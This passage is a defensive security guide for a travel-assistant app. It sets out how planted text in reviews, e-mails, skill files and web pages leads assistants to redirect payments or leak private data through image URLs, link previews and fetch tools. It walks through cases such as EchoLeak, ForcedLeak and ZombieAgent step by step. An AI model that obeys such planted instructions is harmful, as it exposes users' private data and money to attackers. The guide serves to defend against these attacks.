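The e-mail about a new account can still lead the model to write something misleading, but the function has no field where the model could put `guestdesk-9020`. At worst, the attacker gets the assistant to propose a payment the user really owes, perhaps earlier than the user intended to pay.

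The identity in step 3 must not come from the conversation. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tried to talk a shopping agent into revealing another customer's data and succeeded in two of ten attempts. In one of these, the agent accepted an identity that the user had typed in.

Server-side orders also protect against planted memories. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes a product page containing an instruction for the assistant to save a note that would replace the payee in later orders. The attack worked on Qwen3-235B but not on GPT-5.4, which used the payee from another product's page. That was the right choice, but the model was still choosing between two web pages. With `pay_balance`, a saved note could not change the payee, because the server creates the order.

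The rule makes payments depend on the company's records, so criminals may try to change those records. Staff should confirm a hotel's new account number through a contact they already have. If a guesthouse isn't in the records, the assistant shouldn't start the payment. The user can pay on the guesthouse's own page instead.

### Approval bound to payee and amount

A European Union rule called dynamic linking requires banks to show the payer the amount and the payee of an online payment. The payer's approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee, so the code stops working if malware or a dishonest intermediary changes either one. Banks may skip this for some payments, including online payments of up to 30 euros, within a cumulative limit.

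In the Seaview example, dynamic linking stops anyone from redirecting the 240 euros after the user has approved the payment to the hotel. It doesn't help if the model has already put `guestdesk-9020` in the link, because the user then approves the attacker's account and the code is valid for that account.

### Payee-name checks

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before the user approves a transfer. Britain has a similar service. If the link gives the payee as "Seaview Hotel" but the account belongs to Guest Desk Ltd, the bank warns the user.

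The attacker can avoid the warning by writing "Guest Desk Ltd" in the link. The bank then reports a match, because the link supplied both the name and the account. The user may accept the unfamiliar name, since hotels often use outside payment companies and the assistant may already have explained the change. An attacker could also open an account under a name like "Seaview Bookings". The check is most useful when the name comes from the user or the booking record. It covers bank transfers, not card payments.

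### Spending limits

A limit of 300 euros per payment wouldn't stop the Seaview attack, because its 240-euro payment is below the limit. Limits work better against large mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes how an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of about 52 million tokens, worth some 450,000 dollars by its operator's estimate, when the stranger had asked for about 320 dollars. The paper points out that even a generous limit would have caught that.

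Criminals can set prices low enough to stay under a payment limit. According to SC Media, Zscaler suspects that the attacker behind the three-dollar licence kept prices between one and five dollars for this reason. The app should therefore also limit the daily total and the number of payments, and always ask the user before the first payment to a new payee, however small.

### Signed authorisations for agents

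Several new protocols, including x402, MPP, ACP and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), let software agents pay. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) compares these four. AP2 is the best example of how signed authorisations work. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses AP2 version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026.

In AP2, the merchant first signs the checkout, which lists what the user is buying and the price. A component that doesn't use a language model then shows these details to the user and collects the approval. AP2 calls its signed authorisations mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user agreed to the checkout, and the Payment Mandate shows this to the payment companies. Both contain the same hash, a short fingerprint of the merchant's signed checkout, so nobody can reuse the payment authorisation for a different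 purchase.

The user can also authorise a purchase in advance by signing limits on it, then leave the agent to sign the actual purchase later with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies each check that the purchase stays within the limits. A limit such as "Pay Seaview up to 240 euros, once" would exclude the attacker's account, but "pay my hotel up to 250 euros" might not.

These signatures protect the purchase only after the agent has put it together. If the agent takes a checkout from the attacker's shop, the attacker signs it as the merchant, the hashes match and every signature is valid. Debi and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with a shopping agent built on AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When a product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The test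 used one request and an older model, and the user would still have had to approve the purchase.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high in at least one set-up. They demonstrated all eight on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment to test.

The table shows what each protection does against four kinds of attack.

| Protection | Payee swapped before approval | Details changed after approval | Many small payments | False shop the user accepts |
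|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order fetched by the server | Stops it | No effect | Stops it | Stops it unless the shop is in the records |
| Approval bound to payee and amount | Helps only if the user notices | Stops it | Stops it if each payment needs approval | No effect |
| Payee-name check | Warns if the link keeps the hotel's name | No effect | No effect | Warns only if the names differ |
| Spending limit | No effect below the limit | Limits the loss | Limits the loss if it counts the total | Limits the loss |
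| Signed agent authorisation | Stops it if it names the hotel | Stops it | Stops it if it allows only one payment | No effect |

### When the user approves a false merchant

The case in the last column is the hardest to defend against. If the assistant recommends a cloned shop and the user decides to buy there, the payee, the amount and the approval all match what the user intended, but the shop is fake. A trustworthy reference can help the model detect this. Zscaler showed 26 models a fake site for DeBank, a cryptocurrency tracker, and none accepted it when they also had the genuine site for comparison. Without the genuine site, one model accepted the fake in one test and a different model accepted it in another. The travel assistant's stored list of hotel addresses can provide that reference.

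Whether the user gets the money back then depends mostly on how they paid.

- **Card:** the buyer can ask the bank to reverse the charge, for instance if the goods never arrive. An agent's mistakes may be harder to dispute. Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-checking company, told Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that banks treat an authorised agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility. The article names American Express as the only card provider that covers mistaken AI purchases.
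- **Bank transfer:** money often arrives within seconds, and a criminal can move it on just as fast. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to 85,000 pounds. Protection in other countries varies.
- **UPI:** Solidgate's *UPI Intent*, a payment company's guide for merchants, lists refunds as possible but not chargebacks, which are reversals through the customer's bank. A refund depends on the seller, who in this case is the criminal.
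- **Cryptocurrency:** nobody can reverse the transaction.

An assistant that has to send users to an unfamiliar shop should therefore point them to card payment where the shop offers it, and not open a transfer or cryptocurrency link for them.

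## Private data carried out inside a URL

A fake shop or login page has to fool the user, but an attacker can steal data the model already has without doing so, because a URL can carry the data off the phone by itself. Security researchers call this data exfiltration, meaning that private data moves to someone who should not have it.

### How the data leaves

Suppose a user asks the travel assistant when check-in starts at the Seaview hotel. As in the phishing example, an attacker has posted a guest review on the hotel's page, and part of the review is written for AI assistants.

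1. The review asks for a small picture from `guest-desk.example` at the end of the answer, with the traveller's name and dates written into the picture's address.
2. The model receives the review and the user's booking as one text. It answers the question correctly and then writes the image.
3. The app finds the image in the answer and requests its address.
4. The attacker's server records the address in its log and sends back a transparent picture one pixel wide.

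The user sees only the right answer. The data left at step 3, and until then it was only text in an answer that the attacker couldn't read. Encryption doesn't help, because `https` hides the part of the address after the domain name from anyone watching the network but not from the server that receives it.

### Parameters, path and host

The model can put the data in almost any part of the URL.

| Where the data is | Example | Does removing the parameters help? |
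|---|---|---|
| Parameters | `https://guest-desk.example/logo.png?d=lisbon-14-may` | Yes |
| Path | `https://guest-desk.example/lisbon-14-may/logo.png` | No |
| Host | `https://lisbon-14-may.guest-desk.example/logo.png` | No |

Gemini's apparent refusal to open addresses with parameters, which SafeBreach encountered, would therefore have blocked only one of the three. The registrable domain is the same in every row, so an app that displays it next to a link shows the user where the link leads but not what data it carries.

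Data in a URL's host name can leak even if the app never connects to the server. To find a server, the phone looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. If nobody has looked up that exact name recently, the query goes to the name server for `guest-desk.example`, which the attacker can run. An app that checks an address only after looking it up has already sent the data. A host name can't exceed 253 characters, so stealing more than that takes several lookups.

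A model can also leak data without writing any of it into a URL. It can spell the data out by requesting a series of fixed addresses, each standing for one letter, so searching URLs for private data can't catch every leak.

### How much fits

Base64 is a common way of writing any data in letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns every 3 bytes into 4 characters, so 300 bytes of booking data become 400 characters. Those 300 bytes can hold about 50 words of English, enough for a name, a phone number, the hotel, the dates and the booking number. The HTTP standard recommends that software support addresses of at least 8,000 characters, so 400 fit easily.

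A limit on URL length would therefore have to be very strict, and it would break ordinary links. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a blog post on detecting such leaks, points out that signed links to cloud storage contain long coded values, and that the chart service Mermaid puts an entire encoded diagram in the path. The most valuable data can be very short, such as a sign-in code, which is often six digits.

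### A link that the user taps

A plain link sends no data until the user taps it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot from February 2024. A phishing e-mail got Copilot to search the user's inbox and write what it found invisibly into a link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar leak in Amazon Q for Business, its workplace assistant, by no longer rendering links.

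The travel assistant can't do that, because people need to open hotel and museum pages. But the rule for labelling a link with its source already helps. The app makes a link tappable only if its URL appears in something the model read, and a URL that contains this user's dates can't have been on the hotel's page beforehand.

### Images that load with the answer

Images load without a tap, so an image URL can leak data without any action by the user. Microsoft had several safeguards in Copilot against such leaks, but a flaw called EchoLeak got past all of them. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

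1. The attacker sent the victim an e-mail with instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's detector looked for text that tries to command an AI, but this e-mail read like a business request to its human recipient. It also asked that the answer not mention the e-mail.
2. When the user later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieved the e-mail along with internal files and followed the instructions.
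3. Copilot's filter removed outside links in the usual Markdown notation. It missed a second notation, which puts the address on a separate line, so a link carrying the data appeared in the answer. The attack still needed a click.
4. An image in the same notation removed the click, but the browser blocked it. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the places from which a browser may load things, and the attacker's server wasn't on it.
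5. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list, and it fetched previews of whatever URL it received. The researchers pointed the image at Teams, and Teams requested the attacker's address with the data in it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

Step 3 would have failed if the filter had checked the Markdown parser's output, where every link notation becomes the same kind of link, instead of searching the text for one pattern.

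Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a separate flaw, found that year in Copilot's business version, that attackers could exploit in a similar way. As in Reprompt, the attack began with a genuine Microsoft link containing a question. The question told Copilot to find an e-mail and put its title into an image address. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answer while still writing it, so the browser had requested the image before the safeguard ran.

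This time the content security policy allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search accepts a picture's address and fetches the picture from Bing's servers, so the researchers put the attacker's address inside a Bing address. In Varonis's example, the stolen title contained a security code. The data was in the path, with underscores for spaces and no encoding, so neither removing parameters nor searching for encoded text would have caught it.

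Many phone apps display answers word by word, so a developer who filters them has to check each piece before it reaches the renderer. Checking the finished text is too late. An app that draws Markdown with the phone's own components also lacks one of the protections Copilot had, a content security policy, because those exist only in web pages. Unless the developer writes an equivalent, the image library will request whatever address the model wrote.

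### Previews and messages in other apps

Even if the travel assistant displays its answers safely, it may still leak data if those answers reach another app. Messaging apps often request each link in a message to show a title and thumbnail. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that these previews let a chatbot in Slack or Discord leak private data without anyone clicking the link. The post credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with the remedy for Slack, which is to send the bot's messages with `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` set to `false` so that Slack doesn't fetch previews.

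In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that the problem had spread to personal assistants. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run themselves and talk to through apps such as Telegram. In PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, planted text leads the assistant to send its user a link with private data in the parameters. Telegram requests the link for a preview, and the data reaches the attacker as soon as the message arrives. OpenClaw's default settings for Telegram allowed this. The fix is one line in the file `~/.openclaw/openclaw.json`:

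```json
{ "channels": { "telegram": { "linkPreview": false } } }
```

PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers turn previews off for a single chat, so people can keep them in conversations with friends. Until then, a developer who connects an assistant to a messaging app has to find that app's preview setting and test it. The same leak can happen when a user copies an answer from the travel assistant into a family group chat. The share button should include only links that pass the link policy.

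E-mail and workplace messages can contain images too. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) describes an attack on an agent that works with its user's Microsoft permissions. The user had added a "skill", a file of instructions found online. An attacker had planted five lines among its 81. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent collected download links for the user's files, put them into image addresses and sent the user a Teams message containing the images. The attacker could download the files once the user opened Teams.

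According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks before it sends an e-mail or posts in Teams. It didn't ask when the recipient was the user, but even those messages can leak data if they contain images. The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7 selected, which found and leaked more documents than the automatic setting did.

The download links also get around the limit on URL length. A spreadsheet with thousands of rows doesn't fit in a URL, but a link to it does, and anyone with one of these links could download the file without signing in.

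### Requests by the assistant's own tools

The travel assistant's page-fetch function can also leak private data. In many products such a function runs on the provider's servers, so the phone has no record of the request. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an e-mail led the agent to search the inbox and then visit a URL containing what it found. The researchers who discovered the flaw reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence of victims.

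A search function can also leak private data if it accepts URLs. In September 2025, an instruction hidden in a PDF got the agent in the note-taking app Notion to put a client list into the path of a URL and submit that URL to its search function, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (20 August 2026) describes the most recent case. When a user asks Grok's web chat to summarise a page, Grok opens the attacker's URL with the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and all the prompts from the conversation in a parameter. The user doesn't click anything and gets no warning. In Adversa's demonstration, the conversation included a health summary.

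Adversa, a security company, reported the flaw to Grok's maker, xAI, on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and the attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa published no success rate and withheld the planted text, so outsiders can't easily check how reliable the attack is. It also didn't test Grok's phone app, but switching to a phone probably wouldn't prevent the attack, because the request comes from Grok's browsing tool rather than the user's screen.

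### Measuring silent leaks

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work and whether anyone would notice them. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their own computers. The user always asked the model to summarise a web page. The model had a secret in its input and a tool that could make web requests, and the page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

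They planted the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text, served the page directly or through a redirect, and asked for the secret in one request or split across four. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total. The model sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of those runs, or 88.1% (the paper's summary gives about 89%). It sent none in 120 runs with harmless pages.

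In 95% of the successful attacks, the leak was visible in the network traffic but not in the answer the user saw. A developer who tests an assistant by reading its answers would have missed these attacks.

Splitting the secret had mixed results.

| | Secret in one request | Secret split over four requests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a request reached the attacker | 238 of 240 | 185 of 240 |
| Runs in which the first request contained sensitive data | 96.7% | 26.3% |

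The second row shows a fall of 73%. Lan and colleagues present splitting the secret across requests as a way to avoid filters that inspect one request at a time, and a four-character piece of a key does look like ordinary traffic. But they count a run if the first request contains any piece of the secret, so splitting should not have lowered the figure much. Either the measurement missed small pieces, or many first requests carried nothing useful. They also report a lower figure for the first three requests together (15.8%) than for the first alone, which is impossible under their definition. It's safer to conclude only that splitting makes the attack less reliable and could make it harder to spot.

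They then tested defences on one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the number of runs that leaked data from 30 to 20. Putting markers around the page's text, as Android Developers recommends, made no difference by itself, and combining the two reduced the number to 17. A list of permitted domains, enforced by code, prevented the leak in all 30 runs, although the model attempted it every time.

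Two filters that looked for secrets inside URLs also had no leaks, but those results are hard to interpret. With one filter on, the model tried to leak data in only 23% of runs, and with the other it never tried. The filters run after the model has written its request, so they shouldn't affect whether it tries to leak data.

### What the experiment leaves open about stronger models

Lan and colleagues' experiment favored the attacker because they gave the model the secret directly, with a minimal prompt and a clearly explained tool. They tested no commercial models, but they argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably.

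Later tests of commercial models mostly suggest the opposite. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also commissioned a test of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a mode that checks actions before they run, and none of 720 attacks succeeded against its three newest models at the time. Willison welcomed that result but wanted more independent confirmation.

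We can therefore infer little from the 88% about an assistant built on a leading model. But PromptArmor's attack on Cowork succeeded five times out of five with models far stronger than Qwen2.5-7B, perhaps because the instructions were in a skill file, which the agent is supposed to follow. A developer who relies on a strong model to resist planted text is also assuming that the text will always come from a source that looks untrustworthy. Smaller models matter too, since many apps use them to save money or to run on the phone.

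### Three conditions

All these leaks need the three conditions that Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The model has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and can send information out. The travel assistant meets all three.

Removing any one of the conditions stops the leak, but the assistant needs the first two for most of its work. It uses private data to tell the user when their flight leaves, and it has to read outside text to see the airline's message about a delay. It loses much less if it can't load pictures from unknown servers.

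The companies that run these products have usually reached the same conclusion. Willison lists 14 earlier leaks in products from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT's Operator agent in February 2025, one of them in Anthropic's Claude app for iPhones. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the way out. (The list also casts doubt on Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from a live product.)

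ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI announced in February 2026 and opened to personal accounts in June, restricts what data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, ChatGPT also may not display images in its answers. Planted text can still reach the model and distort an answer.

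OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most people. Willison infers that ChatGPT's ordinary settings therefore don't reliably stop a determined attacker. That seems right, though OpenAI may also think that few users will face one. The mode's stored pages can be out of date, and a traveller checking tonight's train times needs the live page, so the travel assistant can't simply copy it.

Preventing leaks requires blocking every route the data could take out. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through a Microsoft service that the policy allowed. Some routes don't involve URLs. If the travel assistant could message hotels, for example, an attacker could list a fake guesthouse and receive the data that way.

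### Show the model less

If data can still leak by one route, the damage depends on what data the model was given. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* advises app makers to give the model only the data a task needs and to request as few phone permissions as possible. The travel assistant could apply that advice as follows.

| Data | What the model receives | What ordinary code does |
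|---|---|---|
| Booking | Hotel, dates and a label such as "booking 481" | Displays the guest's name and confirmation code beside the answer |
| Passport and card numbers | Nothing | Fills them into the app's own forms |
| E-mail | Messages from the user's airlines and hotels that match the question | Leaves out sign-in codes and password resets |
| Location | The city | Keeps the exact position for the map |
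| Sign-in tokens and download links | Nothing | Adds the token to a request, or opens the file, after the model has named it |

The app should also give the model only the private data it needs to answer the question. The assistant doesn't need the user's bookings to say when a museum opens, and if the app leaves them out of the request, a malicious museum page can't trick the model into putting them in a URL. This takes some care, because many apps put a user profile and notes from earlier conversations into every request to the model.

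When a question needs both private data and an outside page, the developer can have a separate model call read the page. Adversa AI recommends this for untrusted content, using a call that has no tools or credentials and returns only structured data. To find the check-in time, the travel assistant could send the hotel's page to a model call that has none of the user's data. The app's code would accept only a time such as 15:00, which would block any instruction in a guest review. This doesn't work for open questions, such as what other guests thought of the breakfast, because the answer has to be free text, which can carry an instruction.

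Some of Android Developers' other advice helps less with URLs. It suggests running the model on the phone for very sensitive data, so the data isn't sent to a provider. But a model on the phone can still put that data in an image address, and the app will still request it. It also suggests scanning answers for card numbers and similar patterns before displaying them. Such a scan would miss a number encoded in Base64 and wouldn't cover requests made by tools, which is how the model leaked the secret in *Silent Egress*.

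Users can also limit what an assistant sees. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, advises them to disconnect e-mail, cloud storage and other services the assistant doesn't need, and to keep passwords and recovery codes out of chats. But the travel assistant has to know about a trip to answer questions about it. With the changes in the table, an attacker could still use a planted review to learn that someone will be at the Seaview from 14 May, but not to get the guest's passport number, because the model never had it.

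## Choosing which URLs may load without asking

Even an assistant that sees little private data has to know the hotel and the dates, and the model can put both into a URL that the app requests without a tap. The link policy therefore needs a rule for automatic fetches. Developers have tried five rules, and each has a drawback for users and has failed at least once.

### Load nothing from outside

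The simplest rule is that the app requests nothing from servers its maker doesn't run. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode comes close, but loses many features as a result. OpenAI says it disables live browsing, images from the web, deep research, agent mode and file downloads, as well as the finance and shopping features on personal accounts. Users can turn the mode off for a single chat.

Users lose little if the app loads pictures only from the travel company's own server. The company can keep photos of the hotels it sells there, so the model only names a hotel and ordinary code picks the photo. Users lose pictures from other sites, such as the floor plan on a museum's page, but the app can link to the page instead. The same limit is too strict for web pages, because the assistant often needs the live page.

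The rule fails if another program displays the same text. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's website for developers loaded Markdown images when it displayed the logs of apps built on OpenAI's models. Even if an app blocked every image, the data could still leak when one of the developer's staff opened the log of a suspicious answer. Developers should make log viewers, support tools and notification e-mails show model output as plain text. If they can't change a viewer, they can keep their own log instead of storing answers there.

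### Allow a list of domains

An allowlist lets the app load only from listed outside domains. It stopped every leak that Lan and colleagues tried, but they only tested an attacker's server on an unlisted domain. In several products, other researchers have found a listed domain that would pass the data on to an attacker.

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build AI agents that use their customer records. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how the security company Noma got data out of Agentforce. The attacker sends an enquiry through a company's web contact form, with instructions hidden in the description field. When an employee later asks the agent about the enquiry, the agent also follows those instructions, collects private data about other customers and puts it into an image URL.

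Salesforce's content security policy failed to block the image because, as Willison explains, it permitted every host under `my-salesforce-cms.com`. Salesforce had let that domain's registration expire, and the domain was on sale for as little as five dollars. Noma registered it, and the data appeared in Noma's server log.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted URLs on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also recovered the domain and corrected the old list. The new check runs in the services behind the agent, so a bad entry in the browser's policy is no longer enough on its own to let a URL load.

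An allowed domain can also leak data while its rightful owner still controls it. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on an e-mail app whose policy allowed images from `docs.google.com`. That domain hosts Google Forms, where a single URL can open a form and submit an answer to it. A planted e-mail told the assistant to offer the user a feedback form. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant copied the contents of dozens of e-mails, some with financial, legal and medical information, into the form's URL and wrote that URL as an image. When the browser requested the image, it submitted the e-mails to the form, where the attacker could read them.

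In January 2026, Willison credited Superhuman with treating the case as an urgent incident and fixing it. The same trick worked again in OpenAI's Codex, according to PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*, which dates the report to 21 April 2026. OpenAI has since fixed that too.

Willison describes two more allowlisted domains that let data out. The table also includes the Microsoft services that attackers used against Copilot, and a question that would have exposed each problem.

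| Domain or service on the list | Product | What went wrong | Question to ask before listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `my-salesforce-cms.com` | Salesforce Agentforce | The registration expired | Who renews it? |
| `docs.google.com` | Superhuman | Anyone can create a form that stores what a URL contains | Can strangers collect data there? |
| `webhook.site` | Antigravity, Google's programming tool | The site records requests for whoever set up the page | Can strangers collect data there? |
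| `api.anthropic.com` | Anthropic's Claude Cowork | The planted text included the attacker's own access key, so files went into the attacker's account | Can a request choose whose account receives the data? |
| Teams and Bing | Microsoft Copilot | The service fetched any URL it received | Does it fetch or forward other URLs? |

Few domains outside the company's control pass all these checks. Listing exact hosts instead of whole domains helps, and so does limiting each host to the paths the app uses. The host that delivers pictures needs the same scrutiny. In its advice on a similar flaw in Notion, PromptArmor warns that such a server must not redirect to outside addresses. A server that downloads any picture on request is also unsafe, because it hides the phone's IP address but still passes the rest of the URL to the attacker.

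A shorter list inconveniences users more. A list with only the large hotel chains, for example, leaves out most guesthouses. If the app asks about every site that isn't on the list, it will ask so often that people stop reading the question, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out.

### Check the domain's reputation

A reputation check replaces the developer's own list with a security company's database of known sites. The app can load any site not listed as dangerous, or only sites listed as safe. Either option covers far more of the web than a list kept by hand.

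A site's reputation is a weak test for leaks because it is based on the site's past, and a leak depends on what the model has just written into the URL. A harmless-looking domain can start recording requests at any time. SafeBreach got past Gemini's reputation check by redirecting from a domain with a good record.

ChatGPT had a similar problem. Since December 2023 it has run a check called `url_safe` before loading an image. Tenable (2025), a security company, found that the check accepted links on `bing.com`. Bing wraps each search result in a `bing.com` link that forwards to the site, so anyone whose page Bing had indexed had a link that passed the check. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes an earlier bypass that let an attacker use a web page or PDF to steal the user's past chats.

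Checking every redirect fixes part of this problem, but a trusted site can still record the data itself. A reputation check is more useful for refusing URLs than for permitting them. It can block a known phishing page when the user taps a link, while another rule decides what loads automatically. The app should send the reputation database only the domain or a short hash, because a full URL would expose any private data in it.

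The stricter version refuses unknown sites, which inconveniences users when an honest site is new. For example, it would refuse the site of a guesthouse that opened last month, because the site has no reputation yet.

### Load only URLs the user typed or a search returned

This rule lets a URL load without asking only if the user typed that exact URL or a search returned it, regardless of who owns the domain. The model can't have added private data to such a URL. If a planted instruction tells the model to attach the user's recent answers to an address, the attack fails however it is worded, because the resulting URL doesn't match any that the user typed or a search returned.

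Anthropic built its `web_fetch` tool, which opens pages for its Claude models, on this idea. In June 2026 its documentation, *Web fetch tool*, said that Claude could fetch only URLs from the user or from earlier search or fetch results. It also warned that some risk remained and advised against using the tool where untrusted text and sensitive data are combined.

The flaw was in the words "or fetch results", which let the tool open any link on a page it had already fetched, so the page's author could supply as many URLs as they liked. Willison (2026) reports an attack that Ayush Paul demonstrated in July 2026. A website claimed to need the visitor's name and asked AI assistants to find the right profile by moving through the site letter by letter. Each page linked to the next possible letters. Claude followed the links and spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, and the server's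 log recorded every step. The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing odd.

In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb adds that the user had never told Claude their home city. Claude had inferred it from the name of a school programming event. Withholding a fact from the model doesn't protect that fact if the model can work it out from other information.

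Anthropic said it had already found the flaw itself, and removed the tool's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. That repair apparently covers only Anthropic's own app. The version of the documentation from November 2026, Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source for developers who use the tool through Anthropic's programming interface. They have to turn it off with a setting such as this one:

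```json
"url_sources": {
  "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" },
  "server_tool_results": {
    "type": "only",
    "tools": [{ "type": "tool_reference", "name": "web_search" }]
  }
}
```

The last part permits URLs from searches but not from any other tool that runs on Anthropic's servers. Without the `client_tool_results` line, a model could get a made-up URL accepted by calling one of the app's own tools with it. If the tool returned an error message that quoted the URL, the URL would count as having appeared in the conversation. The fetch tool also refuses URLs longer than 250 characters, and those that seem to contain a password or access key unless the developer or the user supplied it.

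Attackers can still exploit the fact that the tool accepts URLs from "user messages". Willison noted when the tool first appeared that many apps put e-mails and documents into the same message as the user's question. An attacker's URL in an e-mail then looks as if the user had typed it. The travel assistant should therefore pass e-mails and bookings to the model as tool results. When a newsletter link fills in the question, the assistant should also exclude any URLs in it, because the link's author chose them.

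This rule affects users who want to go one page further. After reading the Seaview hotel's front page, the assistant can't open the hotel's parking page unless a search also returns it. dyb suggests letting the assistant follow links on domains that the user has named in the conversation. That would let it open the parking page, but it wouldn't protect a user who has named the attacker's site, perhaps because someone recommended it.

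### Load only URLs that a crawler has already seen

OpenAI adopted a broader version of the rule after an earlier defence failed. In response to ShadowLeak, the theft of e-mail data through ChatGPT's research feature, it had forbidden ChatGPT to alter URLs, so ChatGPT could open a link only exactly as it had received it. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, showed that this wasn't enough.

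1. The attacker sends the user an e-mail containing a ready-made URL for each letter and digit, and one that stands for a space.
2. The user asks ChatGPT to do something with their mailbox, and ChatGPT reads the e-mail.
3. Following the planted instructions, ChatGPT finds a piece of private data, such as a name, and opens the URLs that spell it.
4. The attacker reads the name in the server's log.

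ChatGPT never altered a URL. Radware gave each letter position its own set of URLs, with `a0` for an "a" in first place and `a1` for an "a" in second, so that it could order the letters even if the requests arrived out of order. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version worked every time. In another test, a shared file planted a rule in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeat the theft whenever the user sent a message.

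Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a January 2026 news report, ChatGPT now opens a link from an e-mail only if a well-known public index lists it or the user typed it.

OpenAI explained on 28 January 2026 that a URL already public before a conversation is unlikely to contain that user's private data. It therefore runs a crawler, a program that collects public web pages as a search engine does, without access to conversations or accounts. When ChatGPT is about to load a URL by itself, code looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index. ChatGPT loads the URL if it is there, and otherwise has to try another site or show the user a warning.

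The crawler has to find URLs independently of users' assistants. If the index also included URLs that those assistants had opened, a URL containing someone's travel dates would be treated as public the first time it leaked.

This rule inconveniences users less than the others that stop most leaks. The assistant can automatically open the parking page, since a crawler has probably found it. It can't automatically open a page that went online this morning or a personal check-in link, which usually contains a secret code and shouldn't be in any public index.

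The rule may also let an attacker's link load. The link in the Seaview guest review was on a public page, so a crawler may well have recorded it. OpenAI says the check addresses only data in the URL and doesn't guarantee that the page behind it is trustworthy.

### How much a choice among known URLs reveals

An attacker can also publish a set of URLs, wait for the crawler to index them and then get the model to leak data by choosing among them. Any larger website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit, and an attacker could prepare thousands. OpenAI's *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, which describes the rule in detail, acknowledges this gap. Johann Rehberger, who reported ChatGPT's image leak to OpenAI in 2023, discusses it in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog,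 Embrace The Red.

It's possible to calculate how much such a set can leak. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a choice among N equally likely options reveals log₂ N bits. A choice among 8 URLs reveals 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. A choice among 36 reveals about 5.2. Each further visit adds the same amount, so the total for V visits is

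V × log₂ N

Five visits among 1,000 URLs therefore reveal 5 × 9.97, or about 50 bits. The same formula applies to the July attack on Claude. dyb counts 27 links on each page, or 4.75 bits per visit, and estimates that about 30 visits carried about 143 bits.

The table shows what these numbers mean for data that a travel assistant might hold.

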